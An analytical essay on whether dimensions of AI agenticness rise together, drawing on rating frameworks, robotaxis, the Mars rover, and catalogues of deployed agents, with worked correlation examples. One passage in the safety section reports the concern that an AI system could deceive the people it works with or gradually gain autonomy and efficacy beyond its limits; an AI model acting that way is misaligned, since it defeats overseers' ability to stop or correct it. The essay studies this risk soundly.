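# Do the dimensions of agenticness in AI systems vary independently or rise together?

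## What are the dimensions of agenticness, and what would it mean for them to vary independently?

An AI agent is, roughly, a computer system that pursues goals by acting in some environment with limited supervision from people, but the field has no agreed definition beyond that. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) trace the disagreement back to the 1970s, when the term entered computer science, and note that the leading companies still stress different things. OpenAI describes agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's description emphasizes a language model directing its own process and tool use.

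Many researchers now treat *agenticness* as a matter of degree, meaning the extent to which a system pursues goals in an environment with limited supervision. Most authors split it into several dimensions and rate each separately, but they disagree on which dimensions to include. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) name four: underspecification (reaching a goal without being told how), directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Lassiter and Bent use five, including learning. The philosopher Barnaby Crook lists eight, including embodiment, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, equate agency with goal-directedness alone.

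Five dimensions cover most of agenticness: goal-directedness, planning horizon, autonomy, generality and efficacy. They vary independently if increasing one doesn't raise the others. Their independence matters because several proposals for keeping agents safe depend on keeping one dimension low while others rise.

### The five dimensions

*Goal-directedness* is how strongly a system uses the abilities it has to steer towards an outcome. A commuter who finds the station closed and looks for a bus shows it. Among AI systems, the standard example is a chess program. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung holds that a system has a goal when it keeps seeking some state across many situations and after disturbances, so that attributing the goal helps an observer predict its behaviour. Saying that a chess program is after the queen helps predict its moves, whereas attributing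 a goal to a pocket calculator doesn't help predict what it will do. Dung also describes a more demanding grade, in which a system represents how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, then picks the action with the highest expected value, rather than only repeating what has worked before. Goal-directedness is distinct from ability, since a weak chess program may use all its ability to try to win, while a very able language model may leave most of its ability unused.

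*Planning horizon* is how far ahead, in steps or in time, a system considers the consequences of its choices. Paying into a pension takes a longer horizon than choosing lunch. A reinforcement-learning system (one that learns from rewards) can learn to pass up a reward now to reach a larger one later, and Dung counts this learned sensitivity to intermediate steps as the minimum for planning. A chatbot that carries nothing over between conversations has a short horizon, however clever it is within each one. The evaluation group METR measures something related, the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take humans, but long tasks don't always require much foresight.

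*Autonomy* is how much a system does without a human directing, approving or correcting it. A coding assistant that must ask before each command has less autonomy than the same assistant with permission to run overnight. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade autonomy by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

Other authors define autonomy differently, which can reverse a system's rating. For Dung, the core of autonomy is starting to act by oneself, which ChatGPT doesn't do because it waits for a prompt. Crook similarly rates the autonomy of a neural network that picks videos for a platform's users as low to moderate, because it acts only in response to a user. It would score high if autonomy meant acting without supervision, since nobody supervises its choices. So some disputes about whether autonomy varies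 with other dimensions may be disputes about what the word means.

*Generality* is the range of tasks and domains in which a system performs well. A program that plays only Go has much less of it than a language model that translates, writes code and gives advice.

*Efficacy* is how much a system can change its environment through the actions open to it. The driver of a car has more efficacy than the passenger who calls out the turns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars. Efficacy can also be missing when the other dimensions are high. In Dung's example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with the eyes, lacks efficacy but ranks high on all of Dung's other dimensions.

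### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel turn four dimensions into scales from 0 to 5. They adapt the autonomy scale from the levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars. The "principal" is whoever the system acts for, usually a person or a group of people. In compact form:

| Grade | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
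| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Observes and changes nothing | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Minor impact in a simulation | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One specific task |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | Intermediate impact in a simulation, or minor impact through people | One goal, with a more complex sequence of actions | A family of closely related tasks |
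| 3 | Does most tasks alone; needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Comprehensive impact in a simulation, intermediate through people, or minor in the physical world | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Comprehensive impact through people, or intermediate in the physical world | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard in themselves | Most human cognitive domains |
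| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Comprehensive impact in the physical world | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

The efficacy column combines two ratings. The first is how much the system can change its surroundings: minor (1), intermediate (2) or comprehensive (3). The second is the type of surroundings: a simulation (0), a "mediated" setting where effects reach the world only through people (1), or the physical world (2). The grade is the sum of the two scores, except that a system that only observes gets 0 in every setting. Complete control of a simulation and a small effect on physical objects therefore both get grade 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these grades heuristics and expect the weights to need adjusting for particular uses.

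Goal complexity is more problematic because it combines goal-directedness with planning horizon. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that some definitions of an agent stress long-term planning while others stress meeting an objective however long it takes. Their scale covers both, along with competing objectives and constraints. As a rough proxy, they suggest comparing the length of the plans a system can carry out with what humans need for similar tasks. The step from grade 0 to grade 1 then depends on having a goal at all, and the step from 1 to 2 depends largely on a longer chain of actions.

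The grades leave out how persistently a system pursues its goals. Every grade above zero describes what an agent is *able* to pursue, so two systems that can both break down a week-long project get the same grade even if one of them gives up at the first obstacle. Other frameworks separate goal pursuit from the ability to plan. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, lists acting as if in pursuit of an objective separately from constructing plans and executing them step by step. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) has a dimension called goal persistence, meaning that a system keeps pursuing its goal by changing strategy when an approach fails, and presents it as part of a conception of agency independent of intelligence. A single number that combines goal-directedness and planning horizon cannot show whether they rise together.

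Kasirzadeh and Gabriel read the four grades side by side as an *agentic profile* instead of adding them up, and they draw one for each of four existing systems. Dung's version shows why a total would mislead. Taken literally, he says, "system A is more agentic than system B" is true only if A is at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. Many pairs of systems can't be ordered this way.

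### Four meanings of "independent"

People who say that two of these dimensions are independent can mean at least four different things.

Two dimensions are *conceptually* independent if one can describe a system with a lot of one and little of the other without contradiction. Dung thinks this is true of almost all the dimensions on his list, which has acting for reasons where Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have generality. His exception is goal-directedness. A robot that moves at random needs no help and affects its surroundings, but its freedom and impact serve no purpose, so he takes a minimal degree of goal-directedness to be a precondition for scoring on any other dimension. Above that minimum, he considers every combination coherent. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an experiment on how people assign causal responsibility to AI, relies on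 this kind of independence. Its scenarios raise an AI system's autonomy while holding efficacy, generality and goal complexity fixed, which requires only that the scenarios be coherent, not that anyone build the systems.

Definitions can also make the dimensions depend on each other. Dung measures efficacy by how much a human has to be in the control loop, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a system a lower efficacy rating when its effects pass through people. Under these definitions, placing a person between the system and the world lowers efficacy, and very often autonomy too. Chan and colleagues say that autonomy corresponds most closely to their "directness of impact". Some of the correlation between published ratings of autonomy and efficacy, if there is one, may therefore come from how the terms are defined. Rating efficacy by the actions available to a system, and autonomy by who has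 to approve them, removes most of this double counting.

*Practical* independence means that engineers can build systems high on one dimension and low on another. Feng and colleagues claim this for autonomy, which they treat as a design decision separate from capability. They illustrate it by keeping the model, the tools, the computer the agent works on and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) the same, and varying only how much the agent leaves to the user. At the lowest level, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search queries. Two levels up, the agent drafts the plan and consults the user about it. They also contrast an agent that can call only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background with an agent that has many tools and stops to ask for feedback. These examples are plausible sketches, but a working product would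 prove that its particular combination can be built.

Two dimensions are *statistically* independent if they show no correlation across the systems that exist. The correlation can change over time, because companies decide which systems to build.

*Causal* independence means that raising one dimension does not raise the other. Dimensions can be conceptually independent without being causally independent. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) says that evaluators can assess each dimension independently, but that the dimensions interact, since a better grasp of the environment allows more autonomous operation, and more autonomy drives the development of better ways to handle the environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give examples of a single change that affects several ratings. Advanced reasoning may raise both autonomy and goal complexity, because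 a system that can get past an obstacle no longer needs a person to do it. Causation can also run in only one direction. For example, more generality might increase autonomy without the reverse being true.

A small invented example separates the last three meanings. Suppose an observer sorts 100 AI products by autonomy and generality:

| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 40 (a spelling checker that proposes corrections) | 10 (a chatbot that answers on any subject and leaves all action to the user) |
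| Unsupervised | 10 (a robot that sorts parcels all night) | 40 (an assistant that runs a person's email, bookings and accounts) |

No cell is empty, so autonomy and generality are practically independent: every combination is on sale. Yet 80% of the general products work unsupervised, against 20% of the narrow ones. The usual correlation coefficient for a table like this, with cells $a, b$ in the top row and $c, d$ in the bottom row, is

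$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{40 \cdot 40 - 10 \cdot 10}{50 \cdot 50} = 0.6,$$

where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The correlation might come entirely from demand, if customers who pay for breadth also tend to want the work taken off their hands. Should tastes change, and firms ship 25 products of each kind, $\phi$ would drop to 0 without any change in what engineers can build.

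A zero correlation can also mislead. If broadening a product makes it act unasked more often, but firms respond by adding approval steps to their general products, the counts could again come out at 25 each. Breadth would still have a causal effect, but the approval steps would offset it.

### What a safety plan needs

A plan to limit one dimension needs causal independence between the dimensions, or at least a good idea of how strongly the others pull on it and what resists that pull. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for instance, regard full autonomy as undesirable unless a system's efficacy is wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and its alignment is robust. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which a third party would issue to tell other developers how an agent behaves, so that autonomy becomes a known setting even in a very capable system.

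Dung gives the reasoning behind such limits. If an AI system cannot start activity by itself, or needs people in order to affect the world, then people who notice it working against them can stop helping. He does not regard this as a guarantee, because such a system could still do great damage by deceiving the people it works with, or in the hands of someone who wants the damage, and it might over time find ways to become more autonomous and efficacious. If it did so whenever developers lengthened its planning horizon, a certificate issued at launch would be out of date after the next such upgrade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that profiles change with new tools, memory or deployments, and they see a case for regularly reassessing each deployment.

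The link may be commercial rather than technical. A developer that could keep a person in the loop may still remove that person because customers find approval requests tedious or a rival has already stopped requiring approval. Chan and colleagues point to strong economic and military incentives to build more agentic systems. A commercial link is as bad for a safety plan as a technical one, but a rule that binds all competitors could break it, though it would do little about a technical link.

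### Which evidence bears on which meaning

An existing system that is high on one dimension and low on another is good evidence that the two can vary independently in practice. One clear case is enough to show that a combination is possible, but not how common it is or whether it will last after the next upgrade. The lack of any example is much weaker evidence that a combination is impossible, because perhaps nobody has tried to build it.

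Catalogues of deployed agents bear on independence in the statistical sense, but only for the systems they include. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 systems, all of which had to meet minimum thresholds for autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. It also excludes agents confined to one domain. These criteria are a sensible way to select the systems with the broadest impact, but they remove three of the four cells in the invented table before anyone can compute a correlation.

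Benchmark scores are also statistical evidence, but they measure what systems can do in tests, which may differ from what developers let them do in use. They barely measure autonomy in the sense of how much a system is allowed to do. Trends over time have another weakness, because any two abilities that improve every year will correlate, whether or not one produces the other. Animals provide evidence from outside the AI industry. Dung expects long-range planning to correlate strongly with general intelligence in both animals and AI systems. A species strong in one but weak in the other would show that the two can vary separately in a working mind, but not that they do so under the training methods AI companies use.

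Arguments about shared technical machinery, or about competition turning tools (which give a person information or a proposal) into agents (which carry out the action themselves), bear directly on whether the dimensions are causally independent. However, the proposed mechanisms may be plausible and still weak. Market evidence helps explain why some combinations of the dimensions are common among products and others are rare, and so whether a correlation reflects demand or engineering. The most direct test of causal independence is to deliberately raise one dimension, try to hold the others constant, and then measure all of them. Even then, the result is specific to the model and method tested, and it cannot show whether a company under commercial pressure would keep the others constant.

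## Which combinations of the dimensions have already been built?

Robotaxis carry passengers across cities with nobody at the wheel and do nothing else, while chatbots will discuss almost any subject and leave the acting to their users. So at least some of the dimensions can sit far apart in a working product. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put numbers on this in 2025, when they rated four systems that are all old by the standards of late 2026:

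| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo gets a 3 for autonomy because it chooses its moves without oversight, although people start and end the games. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 2 because a person has to set each task and check the output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can carry out long sequences of actions, such as operating a web browser. A Waymo car handles traffic by itself but may request remote help in unusual cases.

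Dung counts one system as more agentic than another if it ranks at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. This test orders three of the six possible pairs. Waymo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both more agentic than AlphaGo, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more agentic than ChatGPT-3.5. The other three pairs can't be ordered, because Waymo ranks higher than both language models on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, and AlphaGo ranks higher than ChatGPT-3.5 only on autonomy.

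### The correlations, and how little they can bear

The usual correlation coefficient for two sets of ratings $x$ and $y$ is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

The autonomy ratings average 3, so the four systems deviate from the average by 0, −1, 0 and 1, in the order of the table. Generality averages 2.25, with deviations of −1.25, 0.75, 0.75 and −0.25. Multiplying the deviations pairwise and adding them up gives −1, and the squared deviations add up to 2 and 2.75. Therefore

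$$r_{\text{autonomy, generality}} = \frac{-1}{\sqrt{2 \times 2.75}} \approx -0.43, \qquad r_{\text{efficacy, goal complexity}} = \frac{3.5}{\sqrt{5 \times 2.75}} \approx 0.94.$$

The other four pairs correlate positively, between 0.40 and 0.64. Only autonomy and generality have a negative correlation in this table.

These figures describe four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel picked to illustrate different kinds of agent. Each system proves that its combination is possible, but the correlations depend on which systems are in the table. Adding a spelling checker, scored 1 for both autonomy and generality, would move the correlation between the two from −0.43 to 0.22. Removing ChatGPT-3.5 instead would make it exactly 0.

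Random selection wouldn't have helped much with so few systems. If two traits were unrelated and normally distributed, a random sample of four systems would show a correlation of 0.43 or stronger, positive or negative, 57% of the time. A correlation of 0.94 or stronger would turn up only about 6% of the time, but one that high among six pairs isn't very surprising.

The ratings are also ordinal, so a 3 is higher than a 2 by an unspecified amount, but the formula treats every step as equal. If the step from mastering one game to mastering a family of related tasks is four times as big as the step from there to several domains, generality grades 1, 2 and 3 could be relabelled 1, 5 and 6. The order stays the same, but the correlation with autonomy weakens to −0.17.

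Individual grades are also debatable, and the 0.94 correlation between efficacy and goal complexity depends heavily on one of them. AlphaGo gets a 1 for efficacy because it can affect only the outcome of a game and cannot change the rules. But the same scale gives a 3 to a system with comprehensive control of a simulation, and AlphaGo usually controls who wins. Giving AlphaGo a 2 would lower the correlation to 0.82, and a 3 would lower it to 0.43.

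### Narrow systems that act alone

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now offers much stronger evidence than a grade in a table. Its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The company operates in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

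A Waymo map marks the company's "operational design domain" in Northern California, the area where the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allows driverless service. Since November 11, 2026, that permission has excluded freeways. The DMV acted after three Waymo taxis entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 and another reportedly failed to comply with a police vehicle that was slowing traffic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo had already stopped driving on freeways in May, partly over construction sites, then recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. After the ban, it also stopped freeway driving in its other US markets but continued on surface streets.

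The DMV's order reduced what the cars may do alone without changing their skill, so in this case autonomy varied independently of skill. The cars' grade on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale would stay the same, because grade 4 requires only that a system do everything by itself "in certain circumstances", and a car that may use surface streets still does. Two systems with the same grade can therefore operate alone in very different ranges of circumstances.

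The incidents also raise a doubt about how far autonomy can rise in a narrow system. Many involve arrangements that people improvise on the road. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo filed a recall over intersections where officers direct traffic by hand, besides the closed lanes. This followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly obstructed. Handling such scenes may require some general understanding of what people are trying to do. If so, a car allowed to drive anywhere would need more generality than today's cars have.

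Targeted software fixes might be enough instead, but their record so far is mixed. Waymo updated its cars in late 2025 to stop them passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations under investigation came after that update, but that Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

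NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, is narrow and autonomous for a different reason. A radio signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer the rover around a rock in time, and a program called AutoNav does it instead. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that AutoNav evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres the rover travelled in its first Martian year. According to NASA JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*, the rover once crossed a boulder field about half a kilometre wide in roughly a third of the time earlier rovers would have needed.

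AutoNav, the Perseverance rover's navigation software, scans up to 15 metres ahead, picks a path without obstacles and steers the wheels along it, according to an article carried by the broadcaster WDRB. Engineers plan each day's activities and mark areas that the rover must stay inside or avoid. By the end of 2025, the rover's longest drive in one day was 411.7 metres in about four hours and 24 minutes, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). A system can therefore work for hours without supervision while planning only the next few metres.

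NASA later gave the rover some control over its schedule as well. Until October 2023, the rover did its tasks at times the ground team had fixed in advance. Since then, a second program, On Board Planner, has adjusted the schedule on the spot, based on current conditions and how long activities actually take (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). The rover now spends much less time idle. This extra piece of narrow software increased the rover's autonomy but left its generality about the same.

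Automated trading is a similar case. Trading programs place orders faster than any person could approve them, often based on predictions of prices over the next few seconds, and they do nothing but trade.

### Long lookahead in a single domain

AlphaGo chooses each move for its effect on the probability of winning the game, which may end a hundred or more moves later. By that standard its planning horizon is long, but its generality is the lowest in the table. Delivery companies' scheduling software is similar, since it may plan days ahead but can only schedule vans and drivers. It differs from AlphaGo in autonomy, because people usually carry out its timetables.

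Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings obscure this combination because their goal complexity scale gives higher scores for handling many goals, while a Go program looks many moves ahead in pursuit of one. They give AlphaGo a 2 because it has one goal. They give ChatGPT-3.5 a 3, although they say it lacks the active reasoning needed to break down very complex requests.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Goal complexity and generality correlate at 0.64 across the four systems. If the systems are instead ranked by how many steps ahead they plan, with scores of 4 for AlphaGo, 3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2 for Waymo and 1 for ChatGPT-3.5, the correlation with generality is −0.67. That ranking is a rough guess and four systems is a small sample, but anyone who claims that foresight rises with generality needs to say which kind of foresight they measured.

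### Broad systems that only advise

ChatGPT-3.5 scores 3 for generality and 2 for autonomy. A current reasoning model (a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering) has a similar combination when used in a chat window with its tools switched off. It may plan far better than ChatGPT-3.5, but it can only produce text, it waits for a question, and the user decides what to do with the answer.

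A chatbot with little autonomy can still have considerable efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that an agent's efficacy jumps when a company integrates it into services with hundreds of millions of users. On their scale, a system that affects the world only through people can reach grade 4, the same as a Waymo car. A chatbot that shapes the decisions of a whole population could therefore have high efficacy.

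Perseverance allows a closer comparison, because a general model and a narrow program have been used on the same rover. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had Anthropic's Claude models plan two drives, a job that human rover planners normally do. The models used orbital images and terrain slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous route with waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. The engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, checking over 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on the first route and 246 metres on the second, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

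Claude is far more general than AutoNav and planned a route more than ten times as long as AutoNav's 15-metre view, but it only proposed the route, while software like AutoNav moves the wheels. This reverses the usual pattern of agenticness. The engineers chose which system could act, and they could have chosen differently.

Claude did have tools, though. *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write the route in the same command language that human planners use. The engineers estimate that this halves route-planning time. Claude had low autonomy because its output was checked before it reached the rover.

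AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, does one narrow task and cannot act on its results. It returns a predicted structure, and a biologist decides whether to run an experiment. People sometimes cite it as proof that AI needn't be agentic, and it does show that a system can be extremely capable without being an agent. It is much weaker evidence that the dimensions vary independently, because it is low on autonomy, efficacy and generality, and such systems would also exist if all the dimensions rose together.

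### Autonomous, long-horizon and general at once

If grade 3 counts as high, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools was high on all three dimensions in 2025, with 3 for autonomy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. If high means grade 4, none of the four rated systems qualifies. Waymo is two grades short on generality, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one grade short on both autonomy and generality.

Among the systems of late 2026, agents built on language models are the obvious candidates. Claude Code can edit files and run commands, and its user can let it do so without approving each step. When it is given a long programming job on an isolated computer, it arguably reaches grade 4 for autonomy, because it then does everything alone. A large job also involves many subgoals that Claude Code has to put in order.

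Software agents are hardest to rate on generality. The model inside Claude Code can translate a contract or analyse Martian terrain, but an agent that spends the night repairing software is using only one specialty. The system rates high on all three dimensions if we judge it by what the model can do, but if we judge it by the job, it is closer to a robotaxi, with a wider specialty and less risk of physical harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define generality by the domains in which an agent can operate successfully, which favours judging what the model can do. On that reading, software agents probably already rate high on all three dimensions, or come close.

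A convincing example of a system that combines breadth, persistence and autonomy must show all three in one deployment, because a model's profile changes with its tools and surroundings. Combining a model's breadth in a chat window with its persistence on a long coding task and its autonomy in a third product would overstate what has been built. The Mars drives fell short because engineers kept the final decision. Removing their checks would have raised Claude's autonomy immediately, without further training, but nobody would then have caught a bad route before the rover drove it.

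## Do catalogues of deployed agents show the dimensions rising together?

To find out how common each combination of the dimensions is, researchers need a catalogue that records the same facts about many agents. The best known is *The AI Agent Index*, which academics have published in two editions.

For the 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index, a team led by Stephen Casper searched the web, academic papers and benchmark leaderboards from August 2024 to January 2025. The edition's *Further Details* page describes 67 systems in six categories: software, computer use, universal, research, robotics and other. Most specialised in software engineering or computer use. The team took its entry criteria from Chan and colleagues' four characteristics of agency, which don't include breadth, so a narrow agent could qualify. It recorded each system's components, uses and risk management. It couldn't grade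 autonomy on the scale used in the next edition because that scale came out later in 2025.

For the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues studied fewer systems in more depth. They used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to find 95 candidates, and kept the 30 that met their criteria on December 31, 2025. Seven of the nine authors then filled in 45 fields per agent, such as price, tools, memory and autonomy level. Each covered the same group of fields for every agent, which makes the ratings easier to compare across products. A second author reviewed every entry, and the two disagreed on only 37 of the 1,350 fields, but people are more likely to agree when reviewing a colleague's entry than when rating the same product independently. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, and only four of a possible 30 responses were substantive.

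The raters worked from public documents, demos and product interfaces, and ran no experiments. Their autonomy ratings therefore describe how much a product's design leaves to the user, and may miss how the product behaves on a long or unusual job. Where customers build their own agents on a platform, the rating covers the most capable agent a customer could readily set up, so it is closer to a maximum than an average.

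### The five levels

The autonomy scale is the five user roles from Feng and colleagues, numbered L1 to L5. Kevin Feng was also one of the seven raters.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps when called, and may suggest actions | Plans and directs all the work |
| L2 | Collaborator | Works on its share of a joint plan | Edits the plan, and can take over the agent's share at any time |
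| L3 | Consultant | Plans and works on its own over a longer period | Gives feedback and preferences, but may have no way to take over |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone until something blocks it | Responds when the agent is stuck or needs approval |
| L5 | Observer | Does everything | Watches, with no means of getting involved |

In Feng and colleagues' example of the report on generative AI, an L2 agent that meets a paywall tells the user, who decides whether to get the article or skip it. An L3 agent works through its own plan, and the user can comment as it works or pause it to ask for changes. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser for its user, at L2.

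The definitions of these autonomy levels don't mention breadth, so they wouldn't explain a correlation between autonomy and generality in the Index. Planning horizon is harder to separate from autonomy, because L3 already requires an agent to work over an extended period. Staufer and colleagues also record "autonomy level and planning depth" in a single field, so the Index can't show whether those two vary separately.

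### Wide differences in autonomy on the same models

Staufer and colleagues divide the 30 agents into three types and find a different range of autonomy for each:

| Type | Agents | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1–L3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4–L5 |
| Enterprise agents | 13 | L1–L2 while a customer designs the agent, L3–L5 once it runs |

These ranges are approximate. The one for chat agents describes assistants that do one round of work and then wait for the next prompt, of which Staufer and colleagues name only Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Two other products in the same category go higher. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry gives L1–L4, with L4 applying when the user switches on automatic approval. Its *ChatGPT Agent* entry gives L2–L4, because that agent sometimes goes ahead if the user doesn't answer its questions.

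The browser ratings are also uncertain. The AI Agent Index's rater for Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity, never saw it ask for approval and couldn't tell whether it belonged at L4 or L5. According to the Index's entry, the user can stop Comet at any time, which doesn't fit well with L5.

For enterprise agents, the design and deployment ratings apply to different pieces of software. The lower design rating is for an assistant that helps the customer write the agent's instructions, and the higher deployment rating is for the finished agent. For example, the AI Agent Index rates the assistant in Salesforce's *Agentforce* platform L1 and the agents that customers build with it L3–L4.

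A platform may also be broader than an agent built on it. Salesforce advertises Agentforce for eight uses, including customer service, coaching and appointment scheduling, but a business will often build an agent for just one of them. Calling Agentforce both general and autonomous could therefore combine the platform's breadth with the autonomy of a narrow agent built on it.

Autonomy and efficacy also do not always rise together in the Index. HubSpot, a marketing and sales software company, offers Breeze agents that can run at L5, starting by themselves when a record changes. Staufer and colleagues note that these agents mainly act on internal databases and tools, which limits their effect on the outside world. ChatGPT Agent can use websites across the internet, but it has a lower autonomy rating and needs the user's approval before it checks out a shopping cart.

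Nearly all 30 agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Breeze uses only OpenAI models and reaches L5, while ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which also use OpenAI models, are at L1. Staufer and colleagues put "deep research", a mode in which a chatbot spends a long time gathering and summarising sources, at L3–L5, so a single chat product can range from L1 to L5.

If models from one family can power both an L1 chat and an L5 background agent, then autonomy depends heavily on the software and permissions around the model. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that developers can set autonomy separately from capability. The Index has hardly any narrow agents for comparison, so it can't show whether general models tend to get more autonomy than narrow ones.

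The shared models also mean that the 30 products aren't 30 separate pieces of evidence. When OpenAI improves GPT at long tasks, many products can become more autonomous in the same month, which may look like an industry-wide trend even though it has a single cause.

### Breadth against autonomy

Staufer and colleagues give no score for generality. The nearest substitute is the range of uses a company advertises, which gives this picture for four of the agents:

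| Agent | Released | Autonomy | Advertised for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentforce | September 2024 | L3–L4 once deployed | Eight business uses |
| Claude Code | February 2025 | L1–L4 | Coding |
| Comet | July 2025 | L4–L5 | Anything a user can delegate, from email to groceries |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | L2–L4 | Complex tasks from start to finish |

Of the four products, only Claude Code is advertised for a single field, and its highest level is the same as Agentforce's and ChatGPT Agent's. But four products are weak evidence, and advertising is a poor guide to breadth. Staufer and colleagues included Claude Code because it can do general-purpose tasks by writing code, even though Anthropic presents it as a coding agent.

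The two editions can't be combined into a better table. The 2024 edition has narrow agents but no levels, and the 2025 edition has levels but almost no narrow agents. Only 9 of the 45 fields stayed the same between them.

### What the entry rules hide

The 2025 Index's entry thresholds are the main obstacle to inferring a correlation from it. To be included, an agent needed at least L2 autonomy, write access to a computer and a choice of tools. It also had to make at least three tool calls (single uses of another program, such as a search or a file edit) by itself from a high-level instruction, cope with vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

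The requirement of three tool calls is a low bar for a 2025 agent, but the rule against domain-specific agents is much stricter. It excludes GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, and agents that only do legal analysis. The coding agents Devin and Cursor and the legal agent Harvey were also candidates that didn't make the final list, though some of them may have failed a different criterion. Including narrow agents that act alone would weaken a link between autonomy and generality. The search for candidates was also selective, since one of the prompts asked for systems that were "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots".

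A worked example shows how much thresholds can hide. Suppose two dimensions, $x$ and $y$, follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) across all AI products, with an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a true correlation of $\rho = 0.5$. A cataloguer keeps only the products that are above average on both. The share that gets in is

$$P = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Among the products that remain, the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $xy$ are

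$$E[x] = \frac{1+\rho}{2\sqrt{2\pi}\,P} \approx 0.898, \qquad E[x^2] = 1 + \frac{\rho\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{2\pi P} \approx 1.207, \qquad E[xy] = \rho + \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{2\pi P} \approx 0.913.$$

By symmetry, $y$ has the same average and variance as $x$, so the correlation in the catalogue is

$$r = \frac{E[xy] - E[x]^2}{E[x^2] - E[x]^2} \approx \frac{0.108}{0.401} \approx 0.27.$$

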